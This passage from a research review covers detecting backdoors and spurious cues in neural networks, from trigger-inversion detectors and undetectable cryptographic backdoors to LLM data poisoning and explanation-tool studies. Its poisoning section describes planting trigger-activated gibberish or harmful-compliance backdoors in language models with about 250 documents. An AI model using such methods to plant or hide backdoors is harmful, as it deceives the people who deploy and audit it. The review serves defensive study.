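TrojAI, a programme run by the American intelligence research agency IARPA from 2020, concentrated on trained networks. Research teams built detectors, and the test organisers ran them on networks that the teams had not seen. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes trigger reconstruction, also called trigger inversion, as arguably the most successful approach.

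Neural Cleanse, an early method of this kind, takes each class t in turn and looks for a small change that makes the network assign clean images to t:

minimise, over m and p, the average of L((1 − m)x + mp, t) + λ × size(m)

Here p is a pattern, and the mask m sets how strongly the pattern replaces each pixel of the image x. L is again the network's loss, and λ sets the penalty for a large mask. Making the network label pictures of many different things "deer" normally takes a large change, but a small one is enough if a trigger for "deer" has been planted. The method therefore compares mask sizes across classes and calculates an anomaly index for each mask, which is its distance from the median size divided by a typical deviation. Suppose most classes need a mask of about 80 pixels, with a typical deviation of 10, and one class needs only 12. Its index is 6.8, well above the usual threshold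 of 2.

Neural Cleanse assumes that the trigger is small, so it can miss one that covers the whole picture. Xiang and colleagues tried their invisible trigger on three datasets, and on all three the networks with the trigger stayed below its threshold for detection.

Text needs a different search because a word cannot change by a small amount. PICCOLO, one of the TrojAI detectors, replaces a word with a set of probabilities, one for each word in the vocabulary, which it can adjust gradually. This search produces a list of likely trigger words, and PICCOLO then checks whether the network is unusually sensitive to any of them. The PICCOLO paper reports an AUC of about 0.9 on 3,839 networks, half of them backdoored.

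A search for triggers must cover far more combinations of object, position and target class when a network locates several objects in a picture. Existing methods needed 50 hours on average to check one such network, while the TrojAI limit was ten minutes. The detector ODSCAN cut the time to a few hundred seconds by quickly discarding unlikely combinations. Its average accuracy on 594 networks was 94%, compared with 61% for adapted versions of older methods.

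For large language models, the BAIT detector looks for the attacker's chosen response instead of the trigger. It tries each token in the vocabulary as the start of that response and adds it to many ordinary prompts. When the token is correct, a backdoored model tends to assign high probability to the rest of the response, whatever the prompt. BAIT had an AUC of 1.00 in one TrojAI round and averaged 0.98 in its developers' tests.

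The backdoored models in BAIT's tests gave fixed responses to fixed phrases. BAIT's success on them is compatible with the report's summary, which calls large language models an unsolved security challenge and says that new kinds of attack make traditional detection methods obsolete. The summary is about subtler triggers, such as an abstract concept or the context of a conversation. BAIT would also have no fixed response to find if a trigger only changed the tone of a model's answers or made the code it wrote less secure.

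An engineer can find a trigger without being able to tell what it is. One TrojAI team used an image generator to turn rough reconstructions of triggers into clearer pictures, and entered the method in a competition on a network with planted triggers. In the competition's survey, 100 people tried to identify each trigger from eight options. From this team's pictures, 92% recognised a clownfish and 85% a fork, but only 5% recognised the texture of elephant skin. For the four triggers that changed an image's overall style, an average of 12.5% chose correctly, the same rate as guessing.

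### Classifiers that judge networks

Another approach treats detection as a classification task. Engineers train many networks, some clean and some backdoored, and describe each with numbers, such as statistics of its weights. They then train a classifier to tell the two kinds apart and apply it to networks that were not in its training set. In a variant called universal litmus patterns, the classifier uses each network's responses to a few images, which engineers optimise together with the classifier.

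Checking a new network this way is fast because it requires no search for a trigger. However, Reese and colleagues found that weight analysis worked best on small networks when similar reference networks were available, and was much less effective on large ones. The ODSCAN paper says that one test round favoured such classifiers because all its networks came from two architectures and one dataset. In a later, more varied round, ODSCAN ranked first with an AUC of 0.926, well ahead of the second-best entry.

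A classifier trained to distinguish backdoored networks from clean ones can also learn a spurious association. For example, if the backdoored reference networks were trained for longer than the clean ones, the classifier might detect the length of training instead of the backdoor. Testing it on networks from the same collection would not reveal the mistake.

TrojAI researchers also tested how clearly a backdoor shows up inside a language model when the trigger is known. They trained linear classifiers on the representations of 40 models to predict whether a backdoor was active. They placed the last word of the trigger in some clean texts so that a classifier could not succeed just by recognising that word. Across backdoors, the best classifier had a median AUC of 0.993. The average was 0.998 for backdoors trained to respond immediately after the trigger, but 0.865 for those trained to respond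 at any later point. The signal is usually strong, but training the classifier requires examples of the trigger.

Detectors that worked for one kind of network often failed for another, and teams had to do substantial extra work to adapt them. The programme also found no way to remove a known backdoor with certainty while preserving the network's normal performance.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can detect

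Even better detectors may miss some backdoors. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows how to construct backdoors that no efficient detector can find, provided that certain cryptographic problems are as hard as researchers believe. In the paper's example, a bank pays an outside company to train a network for approving loans. The company could secretly sell advice on which digits of an application to change so that the network approves it.

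In their definition, the dishonest trainer produces a network h and a secret key. With the key, the trainer can turn any input x into a very similar input x′ that gets the opposite answer from h. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can distinguish h from an honestly trained network noticeably better than by guessing. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

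One method can plant a backdoor in any classifier using digital signatures, which anyone can verify but only the holder of a secret key can create. The backdoor activates only when the input contains a valid signature. A tester who can only submit inputs and read the answers cannot find an input on which the backdoored network differs from the original. Seeing some triggered inputs would not help the tester make new ones.

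A tester who can read the weights might recognise the part that checks the signature. A second construction prevents this, but only for certain simple networks whose first layer consists of random numbers that training doesn't change. The dishonest trainer uses the normal training method and data, and alters only the random numbers. To detect the change, a tester would have to solve a problem that researchers believe is hard, related either to lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) or to finding a hidden group in a random network of connections. Methods such as spectral signatures therefore fail, even if the tester has the weights and all the training data.

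These results apply only to some backdoors. The construction that is undetectable even to someone who can inspect the weights does not cover ordinary deep networks, and the attacker has to control the training itself. Goldwasser and colleagues note that spectral methods may well detect backdoors planted by attackers who can only alter the data. The hardness assumptions are also unproven, although much of modern cryptography depends on similar ones.

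The bank could verify the training by supplying the random numbers itself and requiring proof that the company followed the agreed procedure. This helps if the bank is only buying computing power, but not if it also relies on the company to choose the procedure. Further training of the finished network may not help either, since the researchers showed how to make signature-based backdoors survive it. Adding random noise to each input can disrupt a trigger if the bank knows how large the hidden changes may be, but an attacker who knows about the noise can prepare for it.

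### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) explains how a user might remove a backdoor that no test can find. It compares this to handwashing, which removes germs without the need to detect them first.

They illustrate the idea with a program P that adds and subtracts numbers modulo n (keeping only the remainder after division by n) but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To add x and y, the user picks a random number u and calculates

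P(P(x, +, u), +, P(y, −, u))

If all three calls to P are correct, the random number cancels and the result is x + y. This happens with probability 0.85³, or about 61%. Repeating the calculation with new random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error increasingly unlikely, and the user doesn't have to find out which inputs P gets wrong. With 101 repetitions, the chance of an error is at most about 1%.

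A backdoored network may be right about most inputs but wrong about one that an attacker has prepared. The user can instead run the network on random inputs and work out the correct answer from the results, but only if the correct answers for different inputs are related in a known way. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that this works when the correct answers are close to a linear function, a polynomial or one of a class of functions that includes shallow decision trees. Nobody knows a comparable rule for recovering the label of a dog photograph from the labels of random photographs. Goldwasser and colleagues describe the evidence for real networks as preliminary.

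### Reconstructing the rule from examples

In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (October 2026), Kaneko gave a different reply for attackers who plant a backdoor only through the labels of the training data. Many triggers are rules that fit an unlimited number of inputs, so the defender has to recover the rule, not just block known examples. Kaneko argues that recovering the rule is no harder than planting it.

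The proof uses the fact that the attacker plants the backdoor by giving a training procedure a set S of labelled examples, from which the network learns to tell triggered inputs from others. A defender with the same number of labelled examples can run the same procedure and learn an equally accurate rule for detecting the trigger. If no efficient procedure can learn the rule, the attacker cannot plant it this way either.

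Kaneko tested this on four language models with seven to nine billion parameters. In one experiment, the trigger depended on a single secret position in a list of 16 numbers. With 10,000 triggered training examples, the attacker's models followed the rule with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's copies with 85% to 93%. When the rule combined all 16 numbers using secret weights, both the attacker's and the defender's models scored 48% to 51%, about the same as guessing. The attacker's models had memorised many of the training examples but could not apply the rule to new ones.

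The result depends on the defender already having representative examples of the trigger, and getting them is often the hardest part. Kaneko also tested a defender without labelled examples, who used PICCOLO to propose likely triggers and then labelled them by the backdoored model's response. This worked well for triggers made of up to eight separate strings, though it usually needed about three times as many examples when there were more than two strings. But the search used the attacker's chosen output, which a real defender may not know.

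The proof is consistent with the undetectable backdoors because it does not cover backdoors inserted through the random numbers or the weights. It also does not cover attacks that carefully adjust the training inputs themselves, as some clean-label attacks do.

### When a trigger is also a natural feature

Khaddaj and colleagues describe a limit on detection that doesn't depend on cryptography. They pasted hats onto some ImageNet pictures of cats and left the labels unchanged. The trained network was more likely to classify other things as cats if they had a hat. The label "cat" is reasonable for a picture of a cat in a hat, so it is unclear why a detector should flag it.

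An attacker doesn't always need to change the training data. Adding a tennis ball to a picture can make an ordinary ImageNet network classify it as "tennis ball", and earlier researchers found that antlers have a similar effect for deer in CIFAR-10. The TrojAI report calls these cases natural trojans and says that attackers could exploit them like planted ones.

Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that nobody can distinguish a trigger from a natural feature without assumptions about the data or the attack. Each detector therefore assumes something, such as that the trigger is small or that the representations of poisoned inputs form a separate group, and fails when the assumption is wrong. Even unlimited computing power would not remove this limit, because a hat planted as a trigger can look the same as a natural one and differ only in what someone intended.

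They propose assuming instead that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. For a given feature, let g(k) be the network's average output on examples with that feature when k of the training examples have it. The strength of the feature is

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

so a strong feature is one for which an extra training example makes a large difference. To estimate this without knowing the trigger, they trained 100,000 networks on random parts of the training set and measured how each training image affected the output for every other. They then searched for groups of images that strongly reinforced one another, removed the most suspicious 10% of the data (20% in one set-up) and trained a new network.

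This brought accuracy on triggered images to between 83% and 85% in all eight set-ups, compared with as little as 13% for spectral signatures. Clean accuracy fell by roughly two to three points. The assumption initially failed in one of the set-ups with 5% of the data marked. The network learned the trigger so well from half of the marked images that adding more made no difference, and the measured strength was therefore almost zero. Using smaller parts of the training set solved the problem.

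Besides needing a lot of computation, the method finds strong features whether or not anyone planted them. A rare breed of dog can also be a strong feature, since a few extra pictures greatly improve accuracy on that breed. Khaddaj and colleagues reply that a natural feature stronger than the planted one would make a better trigger, so there is no reason for a detector to flag the planted one first. That makes sense for security, but removing the pictures of the rare breed would make the network worse at recognizing it.

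### A nearly constant number of documents

An attacker could write some of the public web text that language models train on. Earlier studies assumed that the attacker needed to control a fixed share of the training text, such as 0.1%, which would be an enormous amount for a large model. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the number of poisoned documents matters much more than their share.

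Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. In the main comparison, each model trained on about 20 tokens per weight, so larger models got more text. The training data included 100, 250 or 500 documents meant to plant a backdoor that would make the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. The backdoor did not work with 100 documents, but with 250 it worked at every model size, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

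They then fine-tuned a model with eight billion weights to obey harmful requests after a trigger. Again, the number of marked examples the attack needed changed little when they increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. They also tested phrases that resembled the trigger, and the model mostly behaved normally. The noise-pattern experiments of Yang and colleagues lacked this kind of control.

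Souly and colleagues note that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset the extra clean text. This cannot explain the fine-tuning result, because the model's size stayed the same. Another likely reason is that ordinary text almost never contains the trigger, so training on clean examples does little to weaken the link. Random variation in clean images, by contrast, partly overlaps with a noise pattern, so training penalizes reliance on that pattern more.

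It is unclear whether these backdoors would survive in a released model. Continued training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. The researchers did not test a realistic version of the later training that turns a model into an assistant. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) studied planted preferences rather than triggers and found that instruction tuning left about 40% of the effect in a model with 65 million weights, but under 15% in models with 709 million and 1.3 billion. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cautions that producing gibberish is much simpler than stealing data, and that the largest model tested was far smaller than the leading ones.

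If the number of poisoned documents does stay constant, outlier detectors will have more difficulty as datasets grow. By the variance formula for spectral signatures, and treating the share of tokens as the share of documents, the trigger would have to shift a document's representation by about 170 natural standard deviations to double the variance in the smallest model's data, and by about 790 in the largest model's data.

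## A controlled test of explanation tools

Backdoor detectors look for signs of tampering, but most spurious associations come from data that nobody has altered. To find these, engineers often use explanation tools, which estimate what a trained network's answer depends on. In a well-known demonstration from 2016, one such tool revealed that a network recognised wolves by the snow in the background, and heat maps of the COVID-19 networks often highlighted the markers on the X-rays. But in several studies, users struggled to find a network's faults with these tools.

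In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tried to resolve this conflict. They chose cues, trained networks to rely on them, and compared how well the tools worked for someone who knows the cue and for someone who doesn't.

### Networks with a chosen cue

The networks had three tasks. One was to sort X-rays of children's hands into five stages of bone development, from infancy to after puberty. The others were to grade arthritis in knee X-rays and to identify ten breeds of dog. The researchers added a cue to the training images of a single class, such as the pre-puberty hands. The cue was a hospital tag reading "MGH", a pair of vertical stripes or a blurred background. They trained a small network and a ResNet-50, with five copies from different random seeds for each setting.

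To check that a network had learned the cue, they added the cue to images that lacked it and that the network had assigned to other classes. The flip rate is the share of these images that the network then moved to the cue's class. This is stricter than the spurious score of Yang and colleagues, because the predicted class has to change, not just its probability. A "spurious" network had a flip rate above 0.85, so adding the tag to 100 hand images from other classes would make it classify more than 85 of them as pre-puberty. A "normal" network had a flip rate below 0.1 for all three cues and every class. The spurious networks therefore relied heavily on their cues, and a tool that misses such a cue would probably miss a weaker one too.

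### Three kinds of tool

Feature attribution scores each pixel by its effect on the output and displays the scores as a heat map. The simplest version uses the gradient, which is the rate at which the score F for a class changes with the value of pixel i:

map(i) = |∂F/∂xᵢ|

Suppose that slightly brightening a pixel in the tag raises the pre-puberty score by 0.30, while the same change to a pixel in the wrist raises it by 0.01. The tag pixel's gradient is then thirty times the wrist pixel's. Adebayo and colleagues also tested three refinements of this method. SmoothGrad averages the gradients over 50 copies of the image with random noise added. Integrated Gradients adds up the gradients as the image fades in from black. Guided Backpropagation traces the output back through the network and discards negative signals on the way.

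Concept activation measures how much a class depends on a concept that the user supplies as a set of example images. The version they tested, TCAV, trains a linear classifier to separate the network's representations of these examples from those of other images. The classifier's weights form a vector v that points towards the concept. For an image with representation h, the sensitivity is

sensitivity = ∇F(h) · v

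where ∇F(h) lists how fast the class score changes with each number in h. If the gradient is (2, 1) and v is (0.6, 0.8), the sensitivity is 2.0, so moving the representation towards "tag" raises the score. In the standard version of TCAV, the final score is the share of the class's images with positive sensitivity. If this holds for 90 of 100 pre-puberty hands, the score for "tag" is 0.9.

The third kind of tool ranks training images by their influence on one test image. It estimates how much the loss on the test image would change if a given training image counted for more:

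influence = −∇L(test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(training)

Both gradients are with respect to the weights, and the matrix H describes how the training loss curves around the final weights. For a test hand with a tag, removing one tagged training image might raise the loss by 0.02, while removing an untagged one might raise it by 0.001. The tagged image would then rank higher, and if the top ten images all have tags, the engineer has reason to suspect the tag. Because such estimates are unreliable in deep networks, Adebayo and colleagues computed them for a linear model trained to imitate the network. The linear model's outputs had a correlation of 0.87 with the network's.

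### Measuring success with and without knowledge of the cue

For heat maps, all three measures use the structural similarity index, which compares two pictures by local brightness, contrast and pattern. The index is 1 for identical pictures and close to 0 for unrelated ones. The researchers treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high.

- **Cue known:** the similarity between a spurious network's map of an image with the cue and an ideal map that highlights only the cue. A good tool scores high.
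- **Cue unknown:** the similarity between a spurious network's map and a normal network's map of the same image without the cue. A good tool scores low, because a user who sees only such images needs the spurious network's maps to look different.
- **False alarm:** the similarity between a normal network's map and a spurious network's map of the same image with the cue. A good tool scores low here too, because the normal network doesn't use the cue.

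In a variant of the false-alarm measure, they compared the normal network's map with the ideal map instead. The table gives the results for hand X-rays with the hospital tag.

| Measure | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cue known | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Cue unknown | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| False alarm | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
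| False alarm, ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

When the image contained the tag, all four tools highlighted it fairly well, but they also seemed to highlight it for networks that did not rely on it. With the plain gradient, the similarity to the ideal map was 0.65 for spurious networks and 0.56 for normal ones. For the dog pictures, the normal networks scored slightly higher, at 0.76 against 0.71. A bright tag in such a map is therefore weak evidence that the network relies on the tag.

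Guided Backpropagation scored highest when the cue was known, but it also had the highest false-alarm scores. Earlier work had found that methods of this type produce maps that hardly depend on the network's upper layers. These maps may highlight a tag mainly because it has sharp edges.

Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023) ran a similar test in *Right for the Wrong Reason*, using a network that diagnosed an enlarged heart from chest X-rays. They added a hospital tag, bright vertical lines or a slanting dark area to some share of the positive images, varying it from 0% to 100%. They mainly measured how many of the cue's pixels, as a share, fell within the top 10% of the heat map. Guided Backpropagation scored about the same whether or not the training images had contained the cue, which is consistent with its high false-alarm scores.

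SHAP, which estimates the effect of each region by hiding different combinations of regions, did much better on the tag but did poorly on the thin lines. Attri-Net, a network that bases its diagnosis on its own heat maps, had the best balance across the three cues. Sun and colleagues conclude that both can reliably identify faulty behaviour. However, they measured this only on images in which adding the cue changed the diagnosis, so every image contained a cue that the map could highlight. They left testing whether people would notice the cue to later work.

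### The blurred background

Adebayo and colleagues call the blur a non-visible cue because people can see a blurred background but are unlikely to think of it as a signal. Even when the cue was known, the heat maps' similarity to the ideal map was only 0.13 to 0.21 for the hand X-rays and at most 0.35 for any task. A heat map scores individual pixels, but blur is a relation between neighbouring pixels and covers most of the image. A network might also detect the blur at a few edges. An accurate map would then highlight only those edges and score badly against an ideal map of the whole background.

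The figures for the hand networks with the blur are not entirely consistent. An appendix table lists 0.49 to 0.92 for what appears to be the same comparison, under an abbreviation that the paper doesn't define. The appendix figures for the tag are close to those in the main results. The appendix table may come from an earlier version of the experiment, but the difference makes the blur result less certain.

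TCAV also failed to detect the blur, even when the researchers supplied blurred images as the concept.

### What a low similarity means

When the tag was unknown, three of the four attribution methods scored 0.35 to 0.39. By the researchers' definition, these low scores are encouraging because they mean the two networks' maps looked different even though no tag was present. The same three methods scored lower for the blur, at 0.24 to 0.29. Only Guided Backpropagation produced similar maps. Yet Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the tools do not reveal an unknown cue.

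The conclusion is still reasonable in practice, because an engineer usually has one network and no normal version to compare it with. A spurious network's map might put more weight on the thumb than a normal network's, but the engineer doesn't know how much weight the thumb should get, so the map would raise suspicion only if it looked wrong by itself.

The measure also needs a baseline, because two normal networks trained from different random seeds may produce rather different maps of the same hand. If their similarity is also about 0.37, the low scores are not a sign of the cue. Adebayo and colleagues trained five networks per setting, so they could have made this comparison, but they do not report it.

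### Concepts and influential images when the cue is unknown

TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, and it did not wrongly report that normal networks relied on them. But an engineer who doesn't suspect the tag would test only medical concepts. For the hands, the researchers used six regions that a radiologist examines, such as the wrist and the finger joints. They found no statistically significant difference between the scores of normal and spurious networks on such concepts. This doesn't prove that the scores were the same, but the engineer would have no evidence of a problem.

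One possible remedy is to have a program propose the concepts. A method called ACE cuts images into segments and groups similar ones into candidate concepts. When Adebayo and colleagues tried the segmentation step, it isolated the tag in only 25% of images and did not work for the stripes or the blur.

Ranking training images by influence worked for all three cues if the test image contained the cue, because more of the top-ranked images then contained it too. The engineer would have to choose such a test image and notice what the top images have in common. A standard quality check on the rankings could mislead the engineer, because it measures the share of top images that belong to the test image's class, and this share rose for spurious networks. If every top-ranked image for a pre-puberty hand is another pre-puberty hand, the network seems to have learned the right thing, but the images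 may rank highly because of their tags.

*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) combines influence with heat maps to show which parts of the training images matter. In one experiment, some training images of dogs had a coloured patch in the corner, and the network increasingly misclassified ships with the patch as dogs. The researchers looked for the patch by adding it to images of ships and explaining the network's answers on them, so they too already knew the cue.

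### Two hundred people judge a network

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to judge networks that classify dog breeds. Participants saw the network's predictions, either alone or with explanations from SmoothGrad, TCAV or influence ranking. They rated how likely they were to recommend the network for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers warned only a randomly chosen group of participants about possible spurious signals. The table gives the median ratings.

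| Explanation | Normal network, no warning | Normal network, warning | Spurious network, no warning | Spurious network, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both the warning and TCAV rejected a spurious network, with a median of 2. TCAV may have had an advantage because it reports a score for each named concept, while users of a heat map have to work out what the bright area is.

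Even without a warning, all three kinds of explanation lowered the median rating of the spurious network from 4 to 3, and the paper marks these differences as statistically significant. With SmoothGrad and TCAV, the normal network kept its median of 4, so participants may have sensed that something was wrong with the spurious one. With influence ranking, the normal network also fell to 3, which suggests that participants had become more doubtful in general rather than detected the cue.

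A one-point difference in these medians is weak evidence, though. Among people who had the warning but no explanations, the spurious network had the higher median rating, 4 versus 3. A rating of 3 is also the middle of the scale, so someone who gives it has not rejected the network.

Only some of the participants were people who would do this work. Thirty were machine learning researchers and 21 were practitioners, while 99 had limited or no familiarity with the field. Experts might do better, but a larger study of clinicians provides little evidence that they would.

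The clinicians in that study diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases and chest X-rays, with help from an AI model. According to The Hospitalist, the researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see the model's predictions with explanations and 231 to see the predictions alone. Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) reports that a standard model with explanations raised diagnostic accuracy by 4.4%. Deliberately biased models lowered it by 11.3%, and the explanations did not reduce this harm.

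The biased models relied on irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* notes that the explanations explicitly highlighted this information. The clinicians had medical training and an accurate picture of what the model used, but their task was to diagnose the patient, not to check the model. The result is therefore better evidence about relying on explanations during ordinary work than about deliberately searching for such cues.

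### Replacing the person with a classifier

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied to Adebayo and colleagues in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*. They asked whether explanations contain information that people fail to see about an unknown cue, and criticised the earlier measures as hard to interpret and impossible to compare between kinds of tool. In their test, heat maps of random noise scored 0.965 on the cue-known measure, while perfect maps scored 1.000. Adebayo and colleagues had found a similarity near zero between random pictures, so the similarity index probably depends heavily on how the values in a map are scaled.

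Their alternative is to train a classifier to predict whether an explanation came from a spurious or a normal network. For each cue, they trained 100 networks of each kind. They trained the classifier on explanations from 70 of each and tested it on explanations from the remaining 30 of each, using new images. Its accuracy is the explainer divergence score. An accuracy of 50% means that the classifier got no useful information from the explanations.

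The idea comes from information theory. If the classifier is as good as possible, its average loss in bits is

loss = 1 − D

where D, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 if spurious and normal networks produce the same distribution of explanations and 1 if the two distributions never overlap. Real classifiers were usually not good enough for this formula to hold, so Cardozo and colleagues reported accuracy instead.

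The test used two collections of simple computer-generated shapes, dSprites and 3dshapes. The cues were a small square, a stripe and noise over the whole image. The table gives the classifier's percentage accuracy for Integrated Gradients heat maps, influential training examples and a method that extracts concepts. The last column covers only heat maps of images that lacked the cue and belonged to classes unrelated to it.

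| Images and cue | Heat maps | Influential examples | Concepts | Heat maps, unrelated images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites, square | 79.9 | 88.7 | 71.5 | 59.0 |
| dSprites, stripe | 83.1 | 88.1 | 70.7 | 68.9 |
| dSprites, noise | 71.7 | 79.5 | 74.4 | 61.0 |
| 3dshapes, square | 100 | 67.5 | 59.5 | 100 |
| 3dshapes, stripe | 99.6 | 86.7 | 72.0 | 99.7 |
| 3dshapes, noise | 98.7 | 70.3 | 56.9 | 98.4 |

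All the accuracies are above 50%, so the explanations contained information about which kind of network had produced them. On 3dshapes, the classifier was almost always right even about unrelated images without the cue, although people could see no obvious sign of the cue in those heat maps. The test also partly supplies the missing baseline, because the classifier had to generalise to networks trained from new random starting weights. The differences between spurious and normal networks were therefore not just chance differences between individual networks.

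But this information may not be about the cue. Cardozo and colleagues also simulated ideal heat maps, which highlight the cue when a spurious network uses it and the shape otherwise. On unrelated images, ideal maps from spurious and normal networks are the same, and the classifier scored 49.2%, so its 100% on real maps must come from some other difference between the networks. Cardozo and colleagues suggest that learning a spurious association changes how a network processes unrelated classes. But the spurious networks also had an easier training task, and the classifier might have learned to recognise the effects of that. Classifiers that look for backdoors in a network's weights have the same weakness.

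The cue was also only partly unknown. The classifier was not given the cue's location, but it was trained on 70 networks that relied on that cue. An engineer who could train such networks would already know what to look for. It would be more realistic to train the classifier on networks that rely on the square and test it on networks that rely on the stripe.

### Tools that suggest the cue in words

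Two more recent studies tested programs that have to name the cue without any hint. Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, used an agent built on a language model that can also interpret images. The agent receives a network and an object that the network recognises, such as a teddy bear. It generates and edits pictures, records the network's scores and proposes an explanation, for example that the network gives higher scores to teddy bears in educational settings. It then generates new pictures with and without that property. If the scores do not differ as expected, it revises the explanation and tries again, up to ten times. In the teddy bear example, pictures of a child playing with the bear scored highest, so the agent changed its explanation.

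Li and colleagues tested the agent on 130 networks with 18 types of dependence, such as a bird detector that responds more strongly to birds on a beach. The agent's explanations predicted the networks' scores better after each round of revision, and better than explanations from three methods that do not revise. When a language model compared the explanations with the true dependence, it chose the agent's about 60% of the time, a fairly small advantage given that 50% would mean no preference.

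They also built ten networks that depended on two properties. Five required both properties, such as a wooden bench on a beach, and the agent found both in four of them. For the other five, either property was enough, and the agent found both in only one, probably because it stopped after finding the first. An older agent without the revision step never found both.

Li and colleagues built the cues into these networks instead of having the networks learn them from data. They combined an object detector with a second network that checks for the chosen property, and lowered the score if the property was missing. Every cue was therefore something that a short phrase can describe and an image generator can draw, unlike a faint noise pattern or a compression setting. The agent also did worse on dependences that rarely occur in real data, such as an apron detector that responds only to aprons worn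 by men. The researchers attribute this to the language model's expectations. All 130 networks had a dependence to find, so the test doesn't measure how often the agent would report one in a normal network.

In *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) tested their method on two networks for each of five sounds. They trained one on clips that also contained a second sound, such as applause with laughter, and the other, a normal network, on clips without it. The method masks short stretches of a clip to find those that most affect the network's answer, and keeps the top 10%. Six audio-language models describe what remains. A text model then looks for descriptions that recur across 30 clips of the class, and the method keeps those on which at least three of the six models agree.

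Four of the five networks trained with a second sound did significantly worse on clips without it, so the researchers concluded that those four networks had learned a shortcut. The method named three of the four cues, reporting "laughter" for applause, "male speech" for cars and "speaking" for liquids. For birds recorded in wind, it reported only "continuous sound". The fifth network, trained on dogs with ticking clocks, showed no sign of a shortcut, and the method did not report clocks. It also did not report any of the second sounds for the five networks trained without them.

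The bird network may have relied on wind less than its scores suggest. Its recall, averaged over birds and other sounds, fell from 0.889 on clips with wind to 0.713 on clips without. But the network trained without wind also had higher recall on clips with wind (0.845) than on clips without (0.762), so the windy clips were probably easier for other reasons.

A user who didn't know the answers would also get some misleading descriptions. For the applause network trained without laughter, the method produced "beep", "crowd noise" and "explosion" as well as "applause". Bolaños and colleagues attribute the beep to music that the masking had cut short and the explosion to a misidentified burst of applause. Most of those clips did contain crowd noise, and the network may have relied on it.

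With this method, nobody has to guess the cue before choosing which clips to explain, which was the main difficulty in the study by Adebayo and colleagues. This works because the second sound was present in every training clip of the class. If only three clips in 500 contained laughter, a sample of 30 would usually include none of them, and the method would discard a description that appeared only once.

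## Searching a trained classifier for unknown cues

A heat map reveals a cue only if the picture contains the cue and somebody looks at that picture's map. To make finding a cue more likely, engineers can compute maps for a whole dataset and group them with a program. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) did this in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* for PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs of twenty kinds of object. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions.

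### The horse tag

The researchers compared a deep network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older method that summarises the small edge patterns in a picture as a long list of numbers and applies a linear rule to them. The two recognised horses about equally well. Average precision, which measures how consistently a classifier ranks pictures of horses above other pictures, was 81.60% for the deep network and 80.45% for the Fisher vector classifier.

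The heat maps for the deep network and the Fisher vector classifier were very different. For one picture, the deep network's map highlighted the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's map highlighted the lower left corner, where the photograph had a source tag. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag near the bottom, and nobody had reported this in the decade or so that researchers had been using the collection. When Lapuschkin and colleagues edited the tag out, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse. When they pasted it onto a picture of a sports car, the classifier classified the picture as a horse. Removing the tag hardly changed the deep network's output, so this example doesn't show a deep network learning a spurious association. The deep network used a different cue, which the researchers found only by grouping the heat maps.

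### Grouping the heat maps

Their method, spectral relevance analysis or SpRAy, works as follows:

1. Compute a heat map for every picture of a class. Lapuschkin and colleagues used layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts from the class score and divides it among the inputs, layer by layer, in proportion to what each contributed. If a unit holds 8 points of the score and its two inputs contributed 3 and 1, they receive 6 and 2.
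2. Shrink all the maps to the same small size.
3. Link each map to the maps most like it, and look for groups with many links inside them and few between them. This is spectral clustering.
4. Estimate the number of groups from the eigenvalues, a series of numbers computed from the links. Well-separated groups give a few small eigenvalues followed by a jump, so 0, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.40 would suggest four groups.
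5. Have a person look at pictures and maps from each group.

The analysis found four groups among the Fisher vector classifier's maps for horse images. One group highlighted the horse and rider, and another highlighted hurdles and other surroundings of riding. The remaining two highlighted the tag, one in upright pictures and the other in wide ones. SpRAy probably separated the two tag groups because it compares where the highlighted areas are, not what they contain. A cue that appears in a different place each time would therefore be harder to group.

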